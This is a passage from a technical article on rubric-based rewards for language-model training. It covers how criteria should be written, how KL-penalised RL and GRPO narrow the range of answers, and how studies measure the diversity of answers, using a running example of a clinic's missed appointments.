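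But preferences cancel out only if they differ. If nine out of ten papers on missed appointments recommended text reminders, criteria drawn from those papers would push the model toward reminders almost every time.

### Too many exact demands

Mei and colleagues made criteria more specific by having a model do research before writing them. Over several rounds of searching, the model gathered facts, constraints and common mistakes related to the prompt, then turned them into yes-or-no criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 1,000 prompts, using rubrics from GPT-5, Gemini or the policy itself. When the policy supplied the rubrics, each newly trained version wrote them for the next round of training.

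Between the first and second rounds, the average criterion in the policy's rubrics grew from 14.7 to 23.6 words, and the share of rubrics containing a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% to 41.7%. One prompt asked whether playing on artificial turf can permanently damage the lungs. A first-round criterion required a mention of the lack of long-term studies, while a second-round criterion required particular declines in lung function, including 0.039 liters a year in athletes and 0.12 in workers. A careful answer that relied on other studies would fail the second criterion.

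After the second round, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.5 to 74.3. Four other benchmark scores fell by less than a point, while the score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, rose from 70.2 to 72.4. Mei and colleagues conclude that "overly specific, threshold-heavy constraints" narrowed the reward signal and reduced transfer to other tasks. The dip also appeared when they trained the original model with only the second-round rubrics, so the rubrics caused it, not accumulated training.

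Thresholds can't be the whole explanation, though. They were nearly as common in the third round, when the MMLU-Pro score recovered to 78.0. GPT-5's rubrics contained them 96.4% of the time and produced the best scores on ResearchQA and another research benchmark. But its criteria averaged fewer than five words and often had levels that gave partial credit. A numerical threshold may do little harm in a short criterion and more in a long one that has several exact requirements. The benchmarks also can't directly measure whether the rubrics excluded good answers, since all three expert-reasoning tests, including MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice.

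The best length for a rubric depended on the task. Lists of 40 to 50 criteria gave an average of 50.6 on the research benchmarks, compared with 48.7 for lists of five to eight. On the expert-reasoning benchmarks, the short lists did better, with 72.8 compared with 69.0 for the long ones.

### Precise without being prescriptive

A grader may also interpret vague criteria in ways their author never intended. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a criterion said that a poem should "avoid alliteration", and the grader failed a poem for containing the words "his heart". The criterion's author fixed this by defining poetic alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. If many criteria are this ambiguous, the reward becomes noisy.

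To find such problems before training, the rubric writers graded a reference response by hand and compared their verdict with the grader's. If the two differed, they revised any ambiguous wording. They then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the grader's verdict changed too. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates a related repair by splitting coarse criteria into finer ones and removing any that are redundant or misaligned.

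The new alliteration criterion didn't exclude any good poems, because the added detail was about how to judge a poem rather than how to write one. The same approach could help with the clinic, where "removes the main cause of missed visits" could become: "Most patients who miss appointments depend on a bus that arrives after the clinic closes; the plan makes it possible for them to be seen." The grader would no longer have to guess the main cause, and the plan could still use later hours, telephone appointments or a visiting nurse. Mehta and colleagues similarly advise putting the correct answer into factual criteria, so that the grader doesn't have to recall it.

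They also advise against splitting criteria as finely as possible. A criterion should cover the smallest unit that still means something. If a rubric splits "matches appointments to the bus timetable" into "mentions the buses" and "mentions appointment times", a plan that schedules every appointment for an hour after the last bus would pass both.

Criteria should also follow the user's intent rather than the literal wording. If someone fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, a literal rubric might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The policy would then learn to ignore the context.

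Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with these rubrics raised the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts by 15.5 percentage points. The model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks. The rubrics clearly work as rewards for following complex instructions, but these figures don't separate the effects of individual pieces of advice. Only 6% of the training prompts were creative writing, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with the widest range of good answers.

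### Can any fixed list be complete?

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that no finite list of criteria works for every possible idea of quality. Take any criteria c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, and let a rubric score answers with a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

R̂ = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ + b

The theorem states that there is some true measure of quality, R, for which even the best weights and constant satisfy

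min E[(R − R̂)²] = Var(R)

The left side is the smallest average squared error that the rubric can achieve. The right side, the variance of R, is the error from giving every answer the average score. For that R, scoring with the rubric is no more accurate than ignoring the answers.

The proof constructs an R that is uncorrelated with every criterion. Such an R always exists when there are more than n + 1 possible answers, because weighted sums of n criteria and a constant can produce at most n + 1 independent patterns of scores.

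For example, suppose one criterion is whether a plan sends text reminders and another is whether it changes appointment times. The clinic's staff can manage either change but not both, and doing neither achieves nothing, so a good plan makes exactly one change. If all four combinations are equally common, half the plans with reminders are good, and so are half the plans without them. The same is true of changing appointment times. Neither criterion on its own predicts quality, and the best weighted sum gives every plan the same score, 0.5.

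The two verdicts together are still enough to identify the good plans. A formula that gave credit for making exactly one change would score every plan correctly, so the theorem is partly about adding criteria up, not only about leaving some out. A third criterion that checked for exactly one change would also solve this case, but with enough different plans, the longer list would fail on some other measure of quality.

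The theorem doesn't show that real rubrics fail this badly. Its R is chosen after the criteria in order to make them fail, whereas sensible criteria usually have some connection to what experts value. Gupta and colleagues say that their theorems illustrate how fixed criteria can fail and don't refute the use of such criteria in practice. Chen and colleagues cite this work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

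The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the remedy in *CARMO*, which is to have a model write new criteria for each prompt. Those lists are finite too, so the same argument applies to the answers to a single prompt, even if developers revise the criteria during training. A better argument for writing criteria for each prompt is the 2.1% improvement that *CARMO* reports on Reward Bench, which tests how well a model identifies the better of two answers.

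### Judging the whole answer

A teacher may know an essay is excellent and still find that it scores poorly on the marking scheme. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that breaking a judgment into preset parts can't capture the full complexity of qualitative work and can distort grades. He identifies six anomalies in how assessors grade, and concludes that explicit grading schemes have a weaker theoretical basis than people commonly suppose and that judging work as a whole deserves further study.

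*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers some experimental support. The researchers constructed model-written answers to 30 real-world legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys then gave 1,539 scores using rubrics and made 1,530 direct comparisons between pairs of answers. The rank correlation with the intended quality order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.150 for rubric scoring and 0.908 for pairwise comparison.

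The gap is large, but part of pairwise comparison's success comes from pooling about 50 judgments per task. On a measure based on individual judgments, pairwise comparison scored only 0.669. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, gives further reasons for caution. The three levels came from different prompts, which made answers better or worse in every respect. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is well suited to detecting that. Nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so weak rubrics may explain some of the result.

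*SoK* also describes a study of US law exams in which pairwise comparison did no better than rubric scoring when the judge had the rubric in both cases. This suggests that comparison and criteria can work together. A judge comparing two clinic plans could use the rubric to recall what matters and still prefer an unusual plan for a reason nobody had listed. But pairwise judges also tend to favor longer answers and answers in a particular position in the pair, and comparing whole answers doesn't remove a judge's preference for familiar methods.

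### Criteria that recognize expert writing

Skilled writers leave things out on purpose, and a rubric that lists desirable contents can penalize them for it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) presents a way to train models to write better, using rubrics aligned with human experts. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed sections such as the introduction from published computer-science papers, had models write replacements, and then asked language models to choose between each original and its replacement.

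The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a standard rubric, the model's version scored higher every time. The first rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalize human authors for deliberate omissions. The clinic's rubric could have the same fault. A plan that changes only the appointment times, so that the staff can tell whether the change worked, might score below one that makes six changes at once.

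Meta's researchers corrected the rubrics by repeatedly revising the instructions for writing them until the expert passages scored higher than the model's. In a preliminary check with 52 sections from 13 papers, seven rounds of revision moved the average gap on the papers held out for validation from 4.2 points in the model's favor to 2.76 points in the experts' favor. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics and repeated the process to find weaknesses in its improved writing.

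In blind tests on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18. For stories, readers preferred it 19 times out of 20. The untrained model's introductions were often overloaded with material from the whole paper, while the trained model's kept closer to what an introduction is for. Training helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where the score rose from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale that set human writing at 10. Novaknown notes that there were only 38 human judgments and that nobody outside Meta had tested the method.

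These results are promising for criteria drawn from contrasts, because the researchers checked that the rubric favored answers they had reason to think were good. But if all the experts write introductions in the same style, a rubric can favor their work by rewarding that style, and a good introduction in another style will lose marks.

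## Why training on a score narrows the range of answers

Training on any single score, whether it comes from a rubric, a program or a preference model, tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. A model trained to write clinic plans can therefore end up producing only one kind of plan, even if the rubric has no unfair criteria. Criteria that give one good approach more points than another add to the narrowing. If every good approach got exactly the same score instead, whatever narrowing remained would be due to the training method, and the rest to the criteria.

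### Where training would end up

Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting model. If training reached the best possible result, the probability of each answer would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer to the prompt, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, R(y) is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The function exp is the exponential, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to rubric rewards, but it holds for any reward.

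Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. The final odds between them are their starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose the clinic's rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the starting model is equally likely to propose text reminders or better transport. The reminder plan meets all ten criteria and the transport plan meets nine, so the reminder plan scores 0.1 higher.

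| β | Odds in favor of reminders | Share of reminder plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the value used in *DeepSeek-R1*, the odds would be more than 10⁴³ to 1. With no penalty, the best possible policy would give only the highest-scoring answer. Switching the penalty off, as Goel and colleagues did, lets a policy move further from its original behavior, but it also removes the only term in the objective that favors keeping the second-best plan. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes it.

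If both plans met all ten criteria, the gap would be zero and exp(gap/β) would be 1 for any β, so the optimum would keep the starting model's ratio of one plan to the other. A model that began with nine reminder plans for every transport plan would end with the same ratio, because neither the reward nor the penalty would shift it.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective itself often favors a narrow range of answers. They count a policy as diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and they identify two common conditions under which even perfect training doesn't produce such a policy. The first is a weak KL penalty combined with rewards that differ, even slightly. The second is good answers with equal rewards but very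 unequal starting probabilities, in which case changing the strength of the penalty (β) doesn't help.

For a rare plan to end up as likely as a common one, it has to score higher by exactly

β × ln(starting probability of the common plan / starting probability of the rare plan)

If the starting odds were nine to one against the transport plan, it would need a score advantage of 0.11 to catch up when β is 0.05, or slightly more than one extra criterion in ten. When β is 0.01, it would need only 0.02. A weak penalty therefore also makes it easier for an unusual plan to overtake a familiar one, if the unusual plan scores better.

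*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives some probability to every answer the starting model could have given. This rules out complete collapse, but the probability can be too small to help users. At odds of 22,000 to 1 against a plan about transport, a user would have to request thousands of plans to have much chance of seeing one.

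The odds in the table depend on the form of the penalty. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the formula uses the usual direction, from the policy to the starting model. Song and colleagues note that GRPO's way of estimating the penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that version too. If the clinic's two plans were the only possible answers, this optimum would give odds of 4.2 to 1 at a β of 0.05 and 20 to 1 at a β of 0.01. These odds still strongly favor reminders, but they leave a noticeable number of transport plans.

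GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2 and gave both answers the same reward. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so much of this collapse probably came from the training process and not from the objective.

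They found a smaller effect on open-ended prompts. When they trained another small Qwen model on chat prompts with a preference-trained reward model, GRPO lowered the average number of meaningfully different answers only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96. The formula describes where training would end, and real runs usually stop well before that.

### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a small gap in scores can count as much as a large one. Suppose a group contains four reminder plans that score 1.0 and four transport plans that score 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are 1 and −1. If the rubric had a hundred criteria and the transport plans missed only one, they would score 0.99, but the advantages would still be 1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group,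 the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher.

The division also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Dividing rewards by 0.05 has the same effect on the balance as multiplying β by 0.05, so a nominal β of 0.04 acts like 0.002 on the original scale.

The magnification is greatest in lopsided groups. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a single correct answer in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group is correct. This helps a rare approach that scores well, but a lone transport plan among fifteen reminder plans would get an advantage of −3.87 for missing one criterion that the others meet.

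Some of the score gaps that GRPO magnifies are noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, uses the term "illusory advantage" for large advantages that come from tiny ones. In *SetGRPO* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues had a grader score the same groups of answers twice against rubrics, and the two gradings sometimes pushed the policy in opposing directions.

Pass-or-fail rewards give all correct answers the same score, but rubric scores tie much less often. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), with eight answers per prompt, ordinary rubric points gave the same score to both answers in 5.8% of pairs on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. Many of the untied pairs presumably differed in quality, but two equally good answers will often get slightly different scores.

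A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), which stops the magnification but leaves the original gap. The division may also matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. On a set of opinion questions, *When Rewards Depend on the Group* found no clear difference between training with and without the division for groups of two, and slightly worse results with it for groups of four.

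### How rare approaches disappear

A good approach can also lose probability because it doesn't appear in the sampled group. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so an update that makes the good plans in the group more likely takes probability from other answers, including good plans outside the group.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often this can happen with pass-or-fail rewards. Let g be the probability that an answer is good, r the probability that it is good and uses a particular rare approach, and N the group size. The probability that a group produces an update without containing the rare approach is

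(1 − r)ᴺ − (g − r)ᴺ − (1 − g)ᴺ

The first term is the probability that the rare approach doesn't appear. The other two remove groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, because those groups don't change the policy.

Suppose half the policy's clinic plans are good, and one plan in fifty is a good plan that relies on a visiting nurse.

| Plans per group | Chance of an update without a good visiting-nurse plan |
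|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |

Medium-sized groups are the worst here, because very small groups often produce no update and large groups usually include the rare plan. Rubric scores seldom tie, so rubric training probably loses the protection that small groups offer. If every group of two produced an update, the figure in the first row would be 96%.

Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at medium sizes it became concentrated on a small share of the correct answers. They caution that the sizes at which this happened depend on the simulation's starting distribution. In training on mathematics, using groups of eight instead of two raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance of solving a problem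 at least once in 256 attempts.

### Chance and the Diversity Decay Theorem

Now suppose that the visiting-nurse plan appears often enough and always gets the same score as the reminder plan. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, show that its survival can still depend on luck. They model training with replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary game theory in which a type becomes more common when its fitness is above the population's average. Here the types are answers, and the training algorithm determines their fitness. Leaving out a small term for randomness in the policy, the odds between answers a and b change according to

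d/dt ln(pₐ/p_b) = φₐ − φ_b

where pₐ and p_b are the answers' probabilities and φₐ and φ_b are their fitnesses. If a rubric consistently gives reminders a higher score, the right side stays positive and the odds keep growing exponentially.

Their Diversity Decay Theorem describes what happens among answers that are all correct, and it gives a different result for each of three algorithms:

- STaR trains a model on its own correct answers. The more common of two correct answers has the higher fitness, so a small lead grows until one answer takes over.
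- GRPO gives all correct answers the same fitness. Their proportions stay the same on average, but nothing restores them if they change by chance.
- Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pushes the probabilities of correct answers toward equality. But it treats ten wordings of one idea as ten answers, so the ideas themselves may not become equally common.

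The theorem covers only these algorithms, not every method that uses a single score.

GRPO bases each update on a small sample of answers. If one group happens to contain more good reminder plans than visiting-nurse plans, the update makes reminder plans more likely, and the next group comes from the altered policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a small population by luck. The typical fluctuation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves it.

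Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with twelve possible answers, eight of them correct and divided among three strategies. With 16 samples per step, GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to settle on one answer. With 64, it hadn't settled after 5,000. Gunjal and colleagues trained for only 300 steps, but the step counts are only roughly comparable because a step in the simulation may change probabilities less than a step in training a language model. Still, drift alone seems to narrow the range of answers more slowly than a consistent gap in scores does.

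Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They argue that without a KL penalty, the more common of two equally rewarded approaches becomes even more likely, even on average, because it appears in more samples and gets more reinforcement. In their simulation, GRPO collapsed to an arbitrary one of three correct answers, although all three started out equally likely.

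The disagreement is about how an update changes probabilities. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, the extra samples a common approach gets are only enough to make it grow by the same percentage as a rare one, so the odds between them don't change on average. Lochab and colleagues give each approach its own adjustable parameter, which moves further when the approach is sampled more often. Neither description is exact for a language model, whose answers all share the same parameters. Both imply that GRPO won't restore a good approach once it has become rare. An approach with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only about 1.6% of groups of sixteen answers.

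### Lost variety carries over to other prompts

A model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so an update to one answer can affect many others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) calculated these effects for correct solutions to mathematics problems in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. Reinforcing one solution tended to reinforce others that used the same method, while solutions that used different methods gained little or became less likely.

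In mathematics experiments, Song and colleagues found that the effect also spreads from one problem to another. They recorded every answer a model gave during training and compared these with the same number of answers from the untrained model.

The trained models gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved problems than the untrained models did. Training on those problems could not have caused this directly, because all the answers to them were wrong and got the same reward, which left nothing to reinforce. Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on the right answers to solved problems had made the models less varied elsewhere. The narrowing also limited how many problems the models solved during training. They solved problems faster than the untrained models at first, but eventually they had solved fewer with the same number of attempts.

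Something similar could happen with rubrics. A policy that learns to favor reminders for clinics where patients forget appointments might start proposing them for clinics where patients can't get a bus. But the second clinic's prompt would usually provide some feedback, because partial credit gives its plans different scores. Good criteria could then correct the habit, whereas Song and colleagues' unsolved problems provided no correction.

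### What this means for writing criteria

A prescriptive criterion creates a score gap between approaches that might otherwise tie. With ten equally weighted criteria and a β of 0.05, one criterion that only the reminder plan can meet multiplies its odds by 7.4 in the standard formula, two multiply them by 55, and three by about 400. If one criterion favors reminders and another of equal weight favors transport, the gaps cancel.

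According to the formula, longer rubrics reduce the harm from each prescriptive criterion. One such criterion in a list of thirty would multiply the odds by only about 2. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo most of this reduction if the plans in a group differ mainly on that criterion.

Even a criterion that every good approach can meet, such as "The plan includes a way for the clinic to tell whether it worked", can narrow the range of answers, at least for a while. It gives equal credit to good plans that meet it and lowers the scores of plans that don't. Its effect during training therefore depends on how often the current policy meets it with each approach. If the policy usually leaves measurement out of its transport plans but includes it in its reminder plans, training will make transport plans less common while also teaching the policy to measure results. The transport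 plans might improve too late to become common again.

Fair criteria can avoid adding a new bias, but they can't restore an approach that the starting model rarely uses. That takes some other change, such as a reward for variety. Fair criteria are most useful when the starting model already proposes several kinds of good plan.

GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group get the same score, so developers have a reason to add criteria that break ties. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the design goal that scores vary whenever answers differ in quality. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues had a model compare two strong answers and add criteria that distinguished them, which improved the trained policy. The effect on variety depends on what the new criterion measures. The criterion "The plan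 estimates how many missed visits it will prevent" could separate careful plans from careless ones, whether they use transport or reminders. "The plan says when each message will go out" could only separate reminder plans from other plans.

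## What measurements show about diversity under rubric training

In theory, training on rubric scores should narrow the range of a model's answers, but how much narrowing researchers find depends on what they count. Suppose two models each write four one-line plans for the clinic.

| First model | Second model |
|---|---|
| Text each patient the day before. | The clinic should offer patients text reminders. |
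| Send SMS reminders one evening ahead. | The clinic should offer patients telephone appointments. |
| A brief phone message prompts people who forget. | The clinic should offer patients home visits. |
| Automated notifications could nudge anyone booked tomorrow. | The clinic should offer patients bus vouchers. |

The first model's four plans have no words in common, but all of them are reminders. Any two of the second model's plans share five of their seven words, yet each takes a different approach.

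### Four measures and what they miss

*Self-BLEU* measures overlap in wording. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Researchers compute BLEU between each answer and the other answers to the same prompt, average the results, and usually subtract the average from 1 so that a higher number means more variety. The first model gets a perfect 1 and the second scores much lower, although the second gives the clinic more to choose from. Self-BLEU detects near-copies well, but it counts a paraphrase as variety.

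*Semantic distance* is meant to fix this. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and researchers average the distances between these lists. The four reminder plans should be close together. But the numbers reflect topic and tone as well as approach, so a dry reminder plan could be closer to a dry transport plan than to a cheerful reminder plan.

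A third option is to have a person or language model read sets of answers and judge which set is more varied. The result depends heavily on the judge's instructions, because a judge can look for differences in approach and ignore differences in style, or the reverse.

The fourth measure sorts the answers into families of methods and computes the *entropy* of the families:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

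Here p is the share of answers in each family. The first model's entropy is 0 because all its plans belong to one family. The second model's is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value for four families. This measure matches intuition for the clinic, but someone has to choose the families. If telephone appointments, home visits and bus vouchers all counted as "easier access", the second model's entropy would fall to 0.56. The measure also ignores differences within a family.

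None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answers. A model that wrote nonsense could score well on all of them, and a model that stopped making a common mistake could appear to lose diversity. It would be most useful to measure variety among good answers, but researchers usually measure it among all answers.

### Medical answers

The most direct evidence about rubric training comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. They compared plain rubric training with their own method, RuscaRL, which shows the policy some of the criteria as hints early in training and then removes them. Both methods trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations. They tracked diversity by generating 16 answers to each test question and computing Self-BLEU and semantic distance.

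Diversity rose quickly at first under RuscaRL and then declined gradually, whereas it collapsed faster under plain rubric training, especially when measured by semantic distance. The sharp fall in semantic distance suggests that the content of the answers was converging, not just their headings and stock phrases.

Some of this convergence was probably desirable. The starting model scored only 23.4 on the test questions, so many of its varied answers must have been poor. Plain rubric training raised the score to 52.0. Zhou and colleagues measured diversity across all the answers, so their curves don't separate the loss of good alternatives from the loss of mistakes.

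The speed of the collapse may also depend on how answers are sampled during training. For most of their models, the researchers used settings that favor likely words. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, those settings quickly narrowed the range of outputs, so they switched to looser ones. The diversity comparison covers only this model and this medical dataset, and the results may differ with other settings.

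### Six stories at a time

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured diversity in creative writing. Its method, also called RISE-RL, gives the policy hints about criteria it keeps missing and stops giving them partway through training. For each of 32 writing prompts, the researchers collected six stories each from the starting model (Qwen3-4B), a version with plain rubric training and a version trained with RISE-RL.

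A DeepSeek model then compared the sets two at a time without knowing which model had written them. It gave each comparison a margin from −3 to 3, where 1 meant that one set was slightly more diverse and 3 meant that it was substantially more diverse. The researchers repeated every comparison in three random orders and converted the average margin into a score:

score = 1/2 + average margin / 6

RISE-RL's diversity score was 5.8% higher than the starting model's, but this doesn't mean its stories were 5.8% more varied. If the starting model scored close to 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, the gain was only about 0.03. That corresponds to a rise of less than a fifth of a point in the average margin, where one point meant "slightly more diverse".

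RISE-RL's 5.8% gain over the starting model also doesn't show whether plain rubric training raised or lowered diversity. In each comparison, one set's gain is the other's loss, so the three models' scores must average 0.5. If the starting model scored 0.50, RISE-RL would be at 0.53 and plain rubric training at 0.47, so plain training would have reduced diversity. If the starting model scored 0.48, both trained models would be at 0.51, and plain training would have increased diversity slightly.

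The judge's instructions limit what we can conclude from the result. The judge was told to look for differences in wording, organization, viewpoint, tone and imagery, but not to require different plots or themes, since the prompt might already fix them. That is fair when a prompt sets the plot, but under similar instructions, six clinic plans that all relied on reminders could count as diverse if one was a letter, another a dialogue and so on.

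A model can keep a habit after training. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-14B was asked for a scene from a gladiator's day before and after RISE-RL training. It wrote two different stories but titled both "The Weight of the Gladius".

Grading stories one at a time can't detect this kind of repetition, because a model that gave everyone the same surprising story could score as well as one that varied its stories. With this kind of grading, plain rubric training improved the full benchmark's score for being "unsurprising or uncreative" from 9.19 to 8.84 (lower is better), and RISE-RL lowered it to 8.13.

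### Ideas that only sound different

The clearest measurements of diversity in approaches, rather than wording, come from a study that didn't use rubrics. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to suggest improvements to software. The reward came from a *verifier*, a model trained on the results of past changes to predict whether a new change would help.

One test used records from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The researchers sorted ideas into five families by what each idea changed: the computing system, the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's parameters), the architecture, the attention mechanism (which relates words to one another) or the loss (the error that training tries to reduce). They first trained a small Qwen model to imitate 79 past ideas, then trained it with GRPO. The model wrote eight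 ideas for each of 28 test prompts before GRPO and eight more for each afterward.

| Measure | Change after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Token entropy (uncertainty about the next token) | −8% |
| Variety of two-word phrases | −4% |
| Average distance between texts, based on their words | −5% |
| Number of families among eight ideas | −18% |
| Entropy over families | −24% |
| Share of the largest family among eight ideas | +29% |

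The wording stayed almost as varied as before, while the ideas became much more alike. In an average set of eight ideas, the largest family of similar ideas grew from 3.9 to 5.1. All the text measures were based on words, so the experiment doesn't show whether distances between embeddings would have revealed the loss of variety.

For one test prompt, the change that had worked was weight decay, a standard optimizer technique that cut about 4 minutes from a 29-minute training run. Before GRPO, one of the model's eight ideas concerned the optimizer. Afterward, none did and five concerned attention, so ranking the eight ideas better couldn't have turned up an optimizer change.

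Ordinary success rates can hide a lack of diversity. For another prompt, the successful change involved both attention and the computing system. The GRPO-trained model proposed eight attention ideas and was counted as correct because attention was one of the right families.

Zou and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the collapse. One was that some families were more common in the training data, but balancing the families left the collapse largely unchanged. The other was that the verifier made mistakes. To test this, they added different amounts of random noise to the verifier's scores and trained a policy at each noise level.

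| Pairs of ideas the verifier ranked correctly | Share of the most common family after training |
|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

The policy concentrated more on one family when the verifier was more accurate. Random noise hides any steady advantage that one family has, and removing the noise lets GRPO reinforce that advantage more consistently. This doesn't make accuracy harmful in itself, but a better rubric grader could have the same effect if the rubric slightly favors one approach.

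### Correcting for favored families

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called SPOD, which adjusts the reward according to an idea's family. It first labels each idea with its family, and then computes

corrected reward = R − β × s × φ

Here R is the original reward, s is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, and β sets the strength of the correction (1 in the main experiments). φ is how many standard deviations the family's average reward is above or below that of a typical family. This average is calculated from a fixed set of reference ideas. The best idea from each family in the group keeps its original reward.

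Suppose a group contains three reminder plans with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and a transport plan with a reward of 0.8. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.07. If φ is 1 for reminders, the rewards of the two weaker reminder plans drop to 0.83, while those of the best reminder plan and the transport plan stay the same. The transport plan's advantage rises from −1.4 to −0.8, so training still discourages it, but less strongly. Training now also discourages the two redundant reminder plans.

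SPOD reduced concentration on all three of the study's tasks. The table gives the share of ideas that belonged to the most common family.

| Task | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO with SPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | 42% | 62% | 34% |
| A company's recommendation system | 42% | 50% | 34% |
| Speeding up the Rust compiler | 23% | 26% | 20% |

The collapse under ordinary GRPO was severe on the first task but slight on the third, so the nanoGPT result is a poor guide to how much narrowing to expect on other tasks. The nanoGPT figures also come from one representative run, though Zou and colleagues say tests with other random seeds supported the main conclusions.

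Token entropy is a misleading measure of SPOD's effect on diversity. It fell by 19% with SPOD and by only 8% with ordinary GRPO, yet entropy over families rose by 6% with SPOD and fell by 24% with GRPO. Adding a reward for token entropy didn't help. The most common family's share still reached 64% on the nanoGPT task, so encouraging a model to be less certain about its next word evidently doesn't ensure that it considers other methods.

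The gains in usefulness were smaller. On the 23 nanoGPT prompts with known answers, the top-ranked idea belonged to a correct family 9 times before GRPO, 5 times after it, and 10 times with SPOD. SPOD therefore avoided the decline seen with GRPO but improved on the starting model by only one prompt. On the recommendation system, where a coding agent implemented the ideas, adding SPOD raised the success rate of the top idea from 68% to 69%. The benefit was larger when several ideas could be tried, with the chance that at least one of the top three would work rising from 79% to 83%.

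Zou and colleagues also simulated 30 rounds of improvement, in which each idea earned the next unused gain that its family had produced in the past. SPOD's gains totaled 246.5, compared with 197.2 for ordinary GRPO, which used about 9 of the 30 rounds on families with no gains left. The simulation shows why variety could matter in a long project, but its rules favor variety because no family can produce more gains than it did in the past.

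Applying SPOD to rubric rewards would raise two difficulties. First, the correction shrinks a family's advantage even when that advantage is real. If reminders do work better at most clinics, SPOD will correct for part of that success as if it were bias. Second, SPOD needs sensible families, which are harder to define for short stories than for changes to a training program.

The labels needn't be very accurate. SPOD still did better than ordinary GRPO on every measure when the researchers replaced 60% of the labels at random. But the apparent size of the benefit depended on the labeling method. SPOD's sets of eight contained 0.79 more families than GRPO's when counted with the original labels, and 0.25 more when counted with a simple keyword-based labeler.

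### A million poems

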